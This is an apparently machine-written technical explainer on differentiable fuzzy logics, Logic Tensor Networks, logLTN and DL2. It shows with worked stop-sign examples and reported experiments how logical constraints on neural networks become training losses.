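# Differentiable fuzzy logics: training neural networks to satisfy logical constraints

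## What does it mean to train a network towards a logical requirement?

A differentiable logic is a language for writing constraints on a neural network, together with a method for translating each constraint into a function usable as a training loss. Differentiable fuzzy logics base this translation on fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. They are meant for cases where people know something about a task that a network would not reliably learn from the training data. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose network must not advise "clear of conflict" while an intruder is dangerously close. A simpler constraint, that every stop sign is red and octagonal, is small enough to work through by hand.

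### Weights, losses and gradient steps

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. To classify an image, it takes in a list of pixel values. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. After several layers, the network produces a list of outputs, such as one confidence per class. A training procedure sets the weights by fitting them to examples. Vehicle's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a tutorial for the specification language Vehicle, adds that people often attach very little meaning to the resulting function. Inspecting the weights therefore won't show whether the network satisfies a rule about stop signs.

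Training works on a loss, a number that is large when the outputs are far from the desired ones. For classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy. When an image has one correct class, cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that class: about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, and about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. A gradient step then moves every weight a little the other way:

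new weight = old weight − η × (∂loss / ∂weight)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. Training repeats this step over many batches of examples, and it can only improve a quantity that changes when the weights change slightly.

Cross-entropy has no term for the rule about stop signs, so a network can score well on its data while breaking the rule. Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022) note in *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* that networks rarely satisfy logical constraints by default, so it makes sense to train for a constraint before trying to prove that the network satisfies it.

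### Why a true-or-false requirement gives no gradient

Logicians build requirements from simple statements with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if ... then" (→), and they use "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃) to range over many objects. In this notation the stop-sign rule reads

∀x: stop(x) → (red(x) ∧ octagonal(x))

In classical logic, "if a then c" is false only when a is true and c is false. Once the network and its cut-offs are fixed, the whole formula is either true or false of that network, so the requirement is a crisp property.

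A crisp property, one that is either true or false, gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Vehicle's *Property-Driven Training*, a later chapter of the same tutorial, illustrates this with a network f that has one input and one output and must satisfy f(0) > 2. The truth value is false for f(0) up to 2 and true above it. If a change of weights raises f(0) from 1.3 to 1.4, the network gets closer to meeting the requirement, but the truth value stays false and its slope is zero. Training can instead use the number 2 − f(0), which is positive when the network breaks the requirement and negative when it meets it. The same change of weights lowers this number from 0.7 to 0.6, and minimising it pushes f(0) upwards until the requirement holds.

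Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, think yes-or-no verdicts are a problem in verification as well as in training. Two nearly identical networks can receive opposite verdicts because they fall on either side of a tolerance, which seems unreasonable to them when the property essentially measures error or distance. They conclude that verification should also rest on a logic of quantities. Training with a graded loss doesn't need that change, since an engineer can use the loss to improve the network and still require a yes or a no before the aircraft flies.

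According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic*, Jan Łukasiewicz and Alfred Tarski introduced an early many-valued logic in 1930, and fuzzy logic itself grew out of Lotfi Zadeh's fuzzy sets of 1965, whose members can belong to a set partially. People most often cite vagueness as the reason for allowing degrees of truth. For example, if 10¹⁰⁰ is a huge number, and subtracting 1 from a huge number always leaves a huge number, then enough subtractions prove that 0 is huge. Fuzzy logic can avoid this conclusion by treating each instance of the subtraction premise as only almost true, so that the small shortfalls in truth add up along the chain.

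Machine-learning researchers borrowed the formulas for a different reason: many of them have slopes that gradient descent can use. When a classifier looks at a sign and outputs 0.7 for "red", the number usually expresses confidence about a yes-or-no fact, not a degree of redness. The philosophical case for fuzzy logic therefore gives little support to its use as a loss, which has to be justified by its results in training. *T-Norms Driven Loss Functions for Machine Learning* (2019) derives losses systematically from fuzzy operators, and combining multiplication as "and" with a negative logarithm yields a generalisation of cross-entropy, a loss already in common use.

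### The operators

Suppose the network looks at one image and outputs 0.9 for "stop sign", 0.7 for "red" and 0.6 for "octagonal". A fuzzy logic treats these numbers as degrees of truth. It is truth-functional: the degree of a compound statement depends only on the degrees of its parts, so each connective is defined by a function on [0, 1].

For "and" that function is a t-norm: a function T of two truth degrees that is commutative, associative and increasing (strictly speaking, never decreasing) in each argument, with T(1, a) = a. On the values 0 and 1 every t-norm agrees with the classical "and". In between there is a lot of freedom, and the three best-known families give three different degrees to "red and octagonal":

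- Gödel: min(0.7, 0.6) = 0.6
- product: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42
- Łukasiewicz: max(0.7 + 0.6 − 1, 0) = 0.3

Probability helps explain the spread. If two events have probabilities 0.7 and 0.6, the probability that both occur can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, depending on how the events are related. Łukasiewicz gives the bottom of that range, Gödel gives the top, and the product gives the correct value for independent events. Which one applies can't be determined from the three outputs, so the person who designs the loss has to choose.

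The standard negation is N(a) = 1 − a. It gives every t-norm a matching t-conorm for "or", S(a, b) = 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b), because "a or b" should mean the same as "not (not a and not b)". "Red or octagonal" has a truth value of 0.7 for Gödel, 0.88 for the product and 1 for Łukasiewicz.

Fuzzy logics commonly define "if a then c" in one of two ways. An S-implication computes S(1 − a, c), the fuzzy version of "not a, or c". An R-implication takes the largest degree b for which T(a, b) does not exceed c, so the conditional is fully true whenever the conclusion is at least as true as the condition. Both kinds never increase as the condition becomes truer and never decrease as the conclusion becomes truer. The two coincide in the Łukasiewicz family.

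An aggregator handles "for all" and "there exists" by combining the truth degrees x₁, ..., xₙ of many instances into one. It must be increasing, return 1 when every degree is 1, and return 0 when every degree is 0. Repeatedly applying a t-norm gives an aggregator for "for all", and repeatedly applying a t-conorm gives one for "there exists". *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) lists the formulas below and several rarer families.

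| | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b (t-norm) | min(a, b) | a·b | max(a + b − 1, 0) |
| a or b (t-conorm) | max(a, b) | a + b − a·b | min(a + b, 1) |
| not a | 1 − a | 1 − a | 1 − a |
| if a then c (S-implication) | max(1 − a, c), "Kleene–Dienes" | 1 − a + a·c, "Reichenbach" | min(1 − a + c, 1) |
| if a then c (R-implication) | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c/a, "Goguen" | min(1 − a + c, 1) |
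| for all | min(x₁, ..., xₙ) | x₁·x₂·...·xₙ | max(x₁ + ... + xₙ − (n − 1), 0) |
| there exists | max(x₁, ..., xₙ) | 1 − (1 − x₁)·...·(1 − xₙ) | min(x₁ + ... + xₙ, 1) |

The Yager family has a parameter p ≥ 1. It computes "and" as max(1 − ((1 − a)^p + (1 − b)^p)^(1/p), 0) and "or" as min((a^p + b^p)^(1/p), 1). It equals Łukasiewicz at p = 1 and approaches Gödel as p grows. At p = 2, "red and octagonal" gets 0.5.

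In the row for "not", Van Krieken and colleagues depart from tradition by using 1 − a throughout. Mathematical fuzzy logic usually derives negation from the R-implication, and for the Gödel and product families that gives a function equal to 1 at 0 and to 0 everywhere else, which is almost crisp again.

The choice of aggregator matters more than the two-part example suggests. If ten instances each have a truth degree of 0.9, Gödel's "for all" returns 0.9, the product returns about 0.35, and Łukasiewicz returns 0. An average, which also meets the definition of an aggregator, returns 0.9. A formula about "every stop sign" covers more images than anyone can evaluate, so in practice training evaluates it on a sampled batch. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that different batches then give the same formula different truth degrees, and that the computation is no longer sound.

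With the product t-norm and the Reichenbach implication, the full stop-sign rule has degree 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.42 = 0.478 on the example image. If a gradient step raises "octagonal" from 0.6 to 0.7, the degree rises to 0.541. How much the degree rises depends heavily on the operators, as does whether 0.478 is an acceptable score.

### The combined loss

Training still has to fit the data, so the usual total loss is a weighted sum:

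total loss = prediction loss + λ × logical loss

The prediction loss is typically cross-entropy. The logical loss comes from translating the constraint, and λ sets its weight. Optimisers minimise, so a fuzzy truth degree first has to be turned into a penalty. The penalty can be one minus the degree, which is 0.522 for the example image, or minus the logarithm of the degree, which is about 0.74. Van Krieken and colleagues minimise the negative sum of the degrees of all the formulas, which has the same gradient as summing one minus each degree.

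A network can perfectly satisfy "every stop sign is red and octagonal" by never recognising a stop sign, because every implication in the table returns 1 when stop(x) = 0. Besides keeping accuracy up, the prediction loss on the labelled examples is the only thing that discourages this solution, and a very large λ would outweigh it.

The weight λ is hard enough to set that it can distort comparisons between logics. In *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024) acknowledge that this difficulty kept some logics from performing at their best in their earlier experiments, so they switched to a method that balances the two losses during training. They also found that the earlier experiments had checked constraints only on images in the training set, where violations were too rare to teach the network much.

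The remedy is to look for violations near the training data. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, use a form that is now common:

total loss at x = prediction loss at x + λ × (largest logical loss at any x′ within ε of x)

"Within ε" means that no pixel value differs by more than ε. The second term amounts to a "for all" over the neighbourhood of x, because if the loss is small at its worst point there, it is small at every other point too.

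### Attacks and verifiers

Nobody can try every point in such a neighbourhood, so the standard substitute is a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established this attack as a training tool. It holds the weights fixed and changes the input. It starts somewhere inside the allowed region, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, moves any pixel that has left the region back to the edge, and repeats. In training, the optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the point the attack found.

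The search may not find the worst point. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of five example images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based searches would not do much better, but, as they acknowledge, it does not rule out an isolated point with a far higher loss. An attack can therefore prove that a network violates the requirement, but not that it satisfies it.

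A neural network verifier takes a network with fixed weights and tries either to prove a crisp property for every input in a region or to find a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that each consist of a network, a time limit, and a specification with a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. The specification describes a counterexample, so the verifier proves the property by showing that no input fits the description. A verifier may also run out of time or return "unknown". A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an unknown earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

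The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds on what each layer can output over the entire region, rather than testing inputs one at a time. If the bounds are too loose to decide the question, it splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. If the bounds showed that the output for "octagonal" stays above 0.55 for every image within ε of the example, no search could find an image there for which it falls below 0.5.

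The stop-sign rule needs some rewriting before a verifier can check it. No formula over pixels defines which images show a stop sign, so the specification must refer to neighbourhoods of particular photographs or to the network's own output for "stop sign". Even these local properties are hard to verify for a network that wasn't trained to satisfy them. The Vehicle tutorial reports an attempt to verify, on 500 images, that small pixel changes do not alter a small clothing classifier's output class. The verifier succeeded on 413 images at the smallest permitted change, and on 149, 19 and none as the permitted change grew.

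## How do Logic Tensor Networks turn rules into a training objective?

Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) is a framework for expressing labelled examples and general rules as logical formulas, then training a network to make all the formulas as true as possible. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016) introduced the framework and its language, Real Logic, in *Logic Tensor Networks*. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in a longer paper with the same title, gave the framework the form that later work builds on.

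### From symbols to numbers

Real Logic looks like ordinary first-order logic, but every symbol stands for something a computer can evaluate. A constant, which names one object, stands for a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph or features that training adjusts. A predicate such as red(x) stands for a function that turns those numbers into a truth degree. This function is usually a neural network whose last layer keeps its output between 0 and 1.

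Variables differ most from their classical counterparts. In Real Logic, a variable x stands for a finite sequence of objects, in practice a batch from the data set, whereas in classical logic it can be any object. If x holds three images, red(x) is a list of three truth degrees. If a formula also has a variable y that holds two objects, it gives a grid of six degrees, one per pair. Fuzzy connectives combine these degrees entry by entry, and a quantifier uses an aggregator to reduce all the entries for its variable to one number.

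The table applies the stop-sign rule to a batch of three images, with the product t-norm and the Reichenbach implication.

| | stop | red | octagonal | red and octagonal | whole rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1, the running example | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.478 |
| Image 2, a clearer stop sign | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.848 |
| Image 3, a give-way sign | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.916 |

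For "for all", Badreddine and colleagues use a generalised mean of the errors, that is, of the amounts by which the degrees fall short of 1:

for all: 1 − ((1/n) × Σ (1 − xᵢ)^p)^(1/p)

there exists: ((1/n) × Σ xᵢ^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1, both formulas are plain averages. As p grows, "for all" approaches the minimum and "there exists" approaches the maximum. A larger p therefore makes the degree of a "for all" rule depend more on the image that satisfies it least. For the three images, the rule's degree is 0.747 at p = 1, 0.682 at p = 2 and 0.565 at p = 6, and the minimum is 0.478.

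The labels become formulas too. Suppose images 1 and 2 carry the label "stop sign" and image 3 does not. "Every image with the label is a stop sign" then has degree 0.842 at p = 2, and "every image without it is not a stop sign" has degree 0.9. Another aggregator combines the degrees of all the formulas into one degree of satisfaction for the whole set. With p = 2 again, the three degrees 0.682, 0.842 and 0.9 combine to 0.787. Training minimises one minus this number, here 0.213, and recomputes it on each batch.

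This loss has no separate cross-entropy term and no weight λ, so the balance between data and rules depends on p and on how many formulas of each kind the user writes.

### From Łukasiewicz operators to the stable product

The 2016 version left the choice of t-norm open. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez paired each formula with an interval of acceptable truth degrees, and the loss measured how far the formula's degree fell outside it. Their experiment used the Łukasiewicz "or" and, as the aggregator, the harmonic mean. The data contained facts about 14 people, covering who smokes, who is friends with whom and, for eight of them, who has cancer. The rules included "friendship is mutual" and "smoking causes cancer". After training, the network predicted cancer for the two smokers whose cancer status was not in the data. The general rules all reached degrees above 0.9 except "smoking causes cancer",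 which reached 0.77. Two people in the data smoke and do not have cancer, so no network could satisfy everything, and training found a compromise. Such compromises are useful when rules have exceptions, but unsuitable for safety requirements, which must always hold.

The Łukasiewicz "or" adds the degrees of its parts and caps the result at 1, so it gives no training signal when the sum exceeds 1. The 2016 version works with clauses, which are statements joined by "or", so the stop-sign rule splits into "not a stop sign, or red" and "not a stop sign, or octagonal". For image 2, the first clause has degree min(0.2 + 0.9, 1) = 1, and a small change in either output leaves it at 1. The same is true of the second clause, and of both clauses for image 3.

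Badreddine and colleagues therefore switched to the product operators, following the analysis by van Krieken and colleagues. The product family still misbehaves at the edges. If a and b are both 0, the slope of a × b is zero in both directions. The "for all" aggregator has a different problem: one factor of its derivative tends to infinity as all the degrees approach 1. Badreddine and colleagues list this as an exploding gradient. Another factor shrinks just as fast, so the true slope stays bounded, but once the computer rounds the errors to zero it has to multiply infinity by zero. Their remedy is to move the inputs slightly away from the dangerous end before applying an operator, using a small number ε:

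away from 0: a becomes (1 − ε) × a + ε

away from 1: a becomes (1 − ε) × a

They call the result the stable product configuration. Its "and" is no longer strictly a t-norm, because "a and true" is slightly greater than a.

Logic Tensor Networks also have guarded quantifiers, which aggregate only over the instances that meet a crisp condition. "For all x with the label 'stop sign': red(x) and octagonal(x)" leaves out image 3 and aggregates 0.42 and 0.81, which gives 0.568 at p = 2, compared with 0.682 for the implication. The two versions are equivalent in classical logic, but in Real Logic every image that is clearly not a stop sign raises the implication's score, even though it provides no evidence about whether stop signs are red. Excluded instances get no gradient. If no instance passes the guard, "for all" returns 1, so with a guard such as "stop(x) > 0.5", a network that never recognises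 a stop sign would still score 1. A guard on human labels avoids this, provided the labels exist.

One experiment in the 2020 paper relied heavily on guards. The training data were pairs of two-digit numbers, with each digit an image from the handwriting collection MNIST, and each pair was labelled only with its sum. The rule is that some set of digits matches the images and gives the labelled sum, and the guard restricts the search to digits that give that sum. A network can learn to read digits this way without any labelled digits. With 1,500 training examples, LTN got 88.2% of the sums right, against 2.1% for a conventional network that predicted the sum directly. DeepProbLog, which computes probabilities instead of fuzzy degrees, had reached 87.2%.

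Training got stuck at the start in about one run in five, and Badreddine and colleagues computed these averages from only the best 10 of 15 runs for LTN and for the conventional network. They also had to raise the exponent of "there exists" gradually from 1 to 6, since holding it at 2 from the start gave poor results. With a high exponent, training reinforces whichever digits the untrained network happens to rate most likely.

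### Computing in logarithms

Van Krieken and colleagues had recommended a different "for all" for the product family. Multiplying hundreds of numbers below 1 soon gives a result that a computer rounds to zero, so they add the logarithms instead. This works well when "for all" is at the front of a formula. But "either all signs in this country are octagonal or all signs are triangular" has the form (∀u P(u)) ∨ (∀v Q(v)), where "for all" outputs a logarithm and "or" needs an ordinary truth degree as input. Moving both quantifiers to the front avoids this mismatch, but training then has to evaluate every pair of u and v, which is 10,000 pairs for two batches of 100. The stable product configuration can express the formula, although it depends on p.

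Badreddine, Serafini and Spranger (2023), in *logLTN*, keep everything in logarithms from start to finish:

- a and b: log a + log b
- for all: the average of the logarithms
- a or b, and there exists: (1/α) × log((1/n) × Σ exp(α × log xᵢ)), a smooth maximum
- not: applied only to single predicates, after rewriting the formula

The maximum is smooth because a plain maximum is a single-passing operator, so only the truest instance would receive a gradient. It uses an average because the more common smooth maximum, which uses a sum, can exceed the permitted range and produced a "truth degree" of about 150 in their experiments. Averaging the logarithms in "for all" keeps a rule about 801 data points from outweighing a rule about five clusters. For negation, they use the identity log(1 − output) = log(output) − z, which holds when a predicate's output is the sigmoid of a raw score z. This avoids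 taking the logarithm of 1 − output when rounding has made it zero.

The new "or", converted back to ordinary truth degrees, is the generalised mean from before with α in place of p, so it gives "true or false" a degree below 1. That degree is about 0.84 at α = 4, the value at which training ends. For example, an image that is certainly not a stop sign, and certainly not red and octagonal, scores about 0.84 even though it satisfies the rule in classical logic.

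The experiments covered three tasks. The first was to group 801 gene-expression samples into five clusters using rules alone. The clusters were scored against the known cancer types, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The second task was the two-digit addition. In the third, a network named objects and their parts in photographs, using labels for only 5% of the training data and rules such as "if a cap is part of an object, that object is a bottle".

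| | Clustering score | Addition, 1,500 examples | Object types, accuracy | Rule violations on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product with summed logarithms | 0.37 | 88.4% | 53.4% | 16,313 |
| Stable product, p = 2 | 0.71 | 62.8% | 1.9% | 1,196 |
| Stable product, p = 6 | 0.62 | 30.5% | 34.5% | 24,325 |
| logLTN | 0.71 | 88.3% | 55.5% | 10,708 |

logLTN is first, tied for first or second in every column, and its main advantage is that it never fails badly. The stable product averages 62.8% on addition with a standard deviation of 37 points over five runs, so some runs learned almost nothing. The earlier average over the best 10 of 15 runs hid such failures.

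The stable product at p = 2 has by far the fewest rule violations but is useless as a classifier, so violation counts mean little without accuracy. Its formula set contained three formulas for the labels and 57 for the other constraints. The lenient aggregator treated the label formulas as outliers, and the network learned to assign every object to a type that hardly any rules mention, such as "background". This is the same failure as the network that never recognises a stop sign, but here an ordinary optimiser produced it on a realistic task.

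### Deriving the loss from the "and"

LTN users choose the connectives, the aggregators and the final "one minus satisfaction" step separately, as do users of semantic-based regularisation, a closely related method that Diligenti, Gori and Saccà published in 2017. *T-Norms Driven Loss Functions for Machine Learning* describes this method as using the average for "for all" and the maximum for "there exists", and penalising each formula by how far its truth value is from 1. Its inventors tried it with all three standard t-norms.

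Giannini, Marra and colleagues (2019), in *On the relation between Loss Functions and T-Norms*, object that the average has "no direct justification inside a logic theory" and does not tell anyone which penalty to use. They derive all of it from one function. A generator g is strictly decreasing on [0, 1] with g(1) = 0, and one can read it as the cost of a truth degree. To compute "a and b", add the two costs, cap the total at the cost of complete falsehood, and convert back:

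T(a, b) = g⁻¹(min(g(a) + g(b), g(0)))

The generator 1 − x gives the Łukasiewicz t-norm, and −log x gives the product, for which the cost of falsehood is infinite and the cap never applies. "For all" is a long "and", so it adds up the costs of all the instances. If the loss is the cost of the whole formula, converting back becomes unnecessary, and for the product family the loss is simply

loss = −log x₁ − log x₂ − ... − log xₙ

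For the labels of the three images, the degrees are 0.9, 0.8 and, for "not a stop sign", 0.9, so the loss is 0.105 + 0.223 + 0.105 ≈ 0.43. This is the cross-entropy of the "stop" output, summed over the batch. The rule can be handled the same way if the R-implication is used for "if ... then". Each image then adds max(0, g(conclusion) − g(condition)) to the loss, which is 0.868 − 0.105 ≈ 0.76 for image 1. Images 2 and 3 add nothing, because their conclusions are at least as true as their conditions. With the Łukasiewicz generator, the loss of a "for all" is min(1, Σ (1 − xᵢ)), which can stay constant at 1 on a large batch. For a hundred instances at 0.98, the sum is already 2.

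In this derivation, the conversions cancel for "and" and for R-implications, but not for the t-conorm, so formulas with "or" or an S-implication need more computation. The derivation also doesn't determine which generator trains best. *T-Norms Driven Loss Functions for Machine Learning* tests several on CiteSeer, a set of 3,312 scientific papers in six subject classes, with the rule that a paper and the papers it cites share a subject. With labels for 90% of the papers, the rule raised accuracy from 72.3% to 79.4% for the best generator. With labels for only 10%, the product family gained about 7 points and Łukasiewicz about 9, perhaps because a milder penalty suits a rule with many exceptions. Training also applied the rule to the unlabelled test papers, so the results don't show that the gains carry over to papers absent from training.

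### Extensions in 2026

Recent work mostly changes what the quantifiers range over. *sLTN* (2026) adds variables for the internal structure of data, such as time steps, positions in a sequence or nodes in a graph, so rules can constrain how one step follows from the last. *Temporal Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) covers both single moments and intervals. The operators have changed less. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), which deals with cases such as loan applications, still uses the two generalised means.

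*NeSySpec* (2026) applies Real Logic, with the product operators, to auditing aircraft engineering specifications. It adds a new kind of guard that checks whether evidence for a constraint is available and excludes the constraint from the verdict if it isn't. This is better than inventing a truth degree, but a good score then covers only the constraints that could be checked, so readers also need a list of the excluded ones.

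### What "satisfied" means in Real Logic

A satisfaction of 0.787 depends on the network, the sample of data and the set of operators. It isn't the share of images that obey the rule or the probability that the next one will. Badreddine and colleagues point out that a classifier can sort every example correctly while satisfaction is 0.7, because the degrees of truth can still rise towards 1.

More worryingly, a batch for which a crisp "for all" is false can score higher than one for which it is true. With a cut-off of 0.5 for each output, all three images in the example batch obey the rule, and the batch scores 0.682. A second batch has 99 images on which the rule has degree 1 and one image with outputs of 0.9 for "stop", 0.9 for "red" and 0.45 for "octagonal". That last image breaks the rule, but the batch scores 0.946.

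The score also measures the formula only on the sampled inputs, so it doesn't show whether the formula holds for a copy of image 1 with slightly different pixels. A user can later evaluate the formula on a test set, but that only covers another sample. Constraints over a whole region of inputs require other tools.

Real Logic defines logical consequence using a threshold q between 0.5 and 1. A formula counts as true if its degree of truth is at least q. It follows from a set of formulas if every network that satisfies the set to degree q also satisfies the formula to degree q. Badreddine and colleagues tested whether "A or B" implies A, which it does not. Ten training runs that maximised "A or B" all ended with both A and B true, which wrongly suggests that the implication holds. A search that tried to make A false while keeping "A or B" true found the counterexample. When such a search finds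 nothing, they assume that the consequence holds, but a gradient search can miss a counterexample, just as a PGD attack can.

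## How do DL2 and Vehicle turn numerical requirements into losses?

Logic Tensor Networks start from predicates that output truth degrees, but many requirements on networks compare numbers. For example, the correct class must score at least as high as its rivals, or a steering command must stay between two limits. DL2, short for "Deep Learning with Differentiable Logic", turns such comparisons directly into penalties. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues presented it in *DL2* (2019) as a tool for training networks and for searching them for inputs with given properties. According to the Vehicle tutorial, the idea comes from a "semantic loss" that Xu and co-authors published in 2018 for logic without quantifiers, and DL2 extended it to some statements with "for all".

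### From comparisons to penalties

In DL2, 0 means true, and larger numbers mean worse violations. The rules fit in a small table, where ξ is a fixed positive number:

| Constraint | Loss |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(a − b, 0) |
| a ≠ b | ξ if a equals b, otherwise 0 |
| a = b | the loss of "a ≤ b and b ≤ a" |
| a < b | the loss of "a ≤ b and a ≠ b" |
| A and B | loss of A + loss of B |
| A or B | loss of A × loss of B |

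Here a and b can be any expressions with a slope almost everywhere, such as a pixel, an output or a sum of outputs.

Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a score of 2.0 and its two rivals 2.3 and 1.5. The requirement "the correct class scores at least as high as both rivals" becomes "2.3 ≤ 2.0 and 1.5 ≤ 2.0", and its loss is 0.3 + 0 = 0.3. Training can lower this loss by raising the correct class's score or lowering the rival score of 2.3. The rival score of 1.5 gets no gradient because its comparison already holds. The weaker requirement "at least as high as one of the rivals" is already met, and its loss is 0.3 × 0 = 0.

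A table in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, by Flinkow and colleagues, swaps the two operators, using the product for "and" and the sum for "or". This must be a slip, because with the product the first requirement would have zero loss even though a rival class outscores the correct one. Their earlier comparison of differentiable logics assigns the operators the same way as the original paper.

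DL2 has no operation for "not". The loss is 0 whenever a constraint holds, regardless of the margin, so the loss for its negation can't be computed from it. DL2 therefore rewrites the formula before translating it, moving each "not" inwards until it applies to a single comparison. "Not (a ≤ b)" becomes "b < a", and "not (A and B)" becomes "(not A) or (not B)". An implication "if A then B" becomes "(not A) or B".

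DL2 needs cut-offs to handle the stop-sign rule. With a cut-off of 0.5 for all three outputs, the rule reads "stop < 0.5, or (red ≥ 0.5 and octagonal ≥ 0.5)". The example image, with outputs of 0.9 for "stop", 0.7 for "red" and 0.6 for "octagonal", has a loss of 0.4 × (0 + 0) = 0. The rule therefore produces no gradient for this image, whereas product fuzzy logic gave it a degree of only 0.478 and would keep adjusting the outputs. If the designer raises the cut-offs for "red" and "octagonal" to 0.8, the loss is 0.4 × (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.12. Its slope is −0.4 for "red", −0.4 for "octagonal" and +0.3 for "stop", so a gradient step raises the first two outputs and also lowers the network's confidence that it sees a stop sign.

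When "or" is translated as multiplication, training tends to move the network towards whichever option is already closer. One constraint in the 2019 DL2 paper, for CIFAR-100 images, which fall into 100 classes, requires the total probability of the classes for people to be either very small or very large. With limits of 0.05 and 0.95, a network that gives people a probability of 0.3 has a loss of 0.25 × 0.65 ≈ 0.16, and training pushes the probability down, whereas from 0.7 it pushes the probability up. At exactly 0.5 the slope is zero, but a small disturbance is enough for training to start moving the probability again.

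Fischer and colleagues argue that DL2's losses are easier to minimise than those of Probabilistic Soft Logic, an earlier method that uses Łukasiewicz operators. If two numbers should both equal 1 and both start at 0.2, the Łukasiewicz "and" is 0 and stays there under small changes. DL2's loss is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, and it falls when either number rises. The loss is defined to be 0 if and only if the constraint holds, although Capucci and colleagues object that in practice it never reaches 0.

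### "For all inputs nearby" as a search

The translation so far applies to a single input. To train for a constraint over a region of inputs, Fischer and colleagues use an adversary to search the region for an input that violates the constraint, and an optimiser to change the network's weights so that this input satisfies it.

Suppose a network's "octagonal" output is 0.6 for an example and must stay at or above 0.55 for every image within ε of it. The requirement holds at the example, so its loss there is 0 and flat, and an adversary has no gradient to follow to increase it. DL2's adversary therefore tries to minimise the loss of the negated requirement, "octagonal < 0.55". At the example, that loss is 0.6 − 0.55 = 0.05, and its slope leads the search towards images with a lower "octagonal" output. If the search reaches an image with an output of 0.48, the original requirement has a loss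 of 0.07 there, which training can then reduce. The drawback is that the negated loss reaches 0 just past the limit, so it gives the search no gradient towards worse violations.

Later work often formulates the search for violations as maximising the logical loss itself. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow and colleagues point out that the gradients of DL2 and fuzzy logics vanish once a constraint holds, even though the search still needs gradients to find nearby violations.

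The condition "within ε of the example" could also go into the adversary's loss, as a penalty for straying too far. Fischer and colleagues found this hard to optimise, because the penalty and the network's output have different scales and the search greedily reduces only one of them. They take the condition out of the formula and use a PGD attack, which moves the image back into the region after every step. This works for any convex region with a fast projection, including cubes, balls and line segments. One round of training then has four steps:

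1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. Separate the conditions that define the region from the rest of the constraint.
3. For each example, run the attack on the negation of the rest.
4. Update the weights to lower the loss of the original constraint at the points found.

A procedure outside the logic therefore handles "for all", which has no translation of its own into a loss. Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023) set out to provide one in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*.

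DL2 can also use these losses to answer queries about a network with fixed weights. For example, a user can ask for an image that differs only slightly from a photograph of a deer but that the network classifies as a truck. Requiring every pixel value in a small colour image to lie between 0 and 255 takes 6,144 comparisons. DL2 passes these to the optimiser as bounds, which leaves 11 terms in the loss. Fischer and colleagues tried 18 kinds of query on networks for five image datasets, with a two-minute limit per query. Most queries succeeded, usually within 40 seconds. When a query failed, it was unclear whether a solution existed.

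### The experiments of 2019

The supervised experiments compared networks trained on cross-entropy alone to networks trained on cross-entropy plus a DL2 loss. The table gives four of the constraints on whole regions. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small images of clothing, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes of animals and vehicles.

| Constraint | Data | Accuracy, without → with DL2 | Constraint satisfied, without → with DL2 |
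|---|---|---|---|
| The correct class keeps a high probability near each image | CIFAR-10 | 92.18% → 92.18% | 0% → 99.95% |
| Outputs change slowly as the image changes | Fashion-MNIST | 92.79% → 81.10% | 0% → 98.64% |
| Near an image of a car, "truck" scores above "dog" | CIFAR-10 | 91.89% → 88.99% | 50.47% → 99.42% |
| On the line between two images, the outputs are close to a matching mixture | Fashion-MNIST | 88.58% → 87.77% | 21.24% → 53.16% |

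In the first row, DL2 appears to improve constraint satisfaction without reducing accuracy, but in the second, accuracy fell by more than 11 points, and in the last, the constraint still failed almost half the time. Fischer and colleagues did not run a verifier, so even the 99.95% result does not prove that the constraint always holds. The comparison networks had no adversarial training, so the gains show what DL2 adds to a network trained without the constraint, but are little evidence of whether it beats ordinary adversarial training. Constraints on whole regions also made each pass through the data roughly ten times slower, compared with about twice as slow for constraints on training images only.

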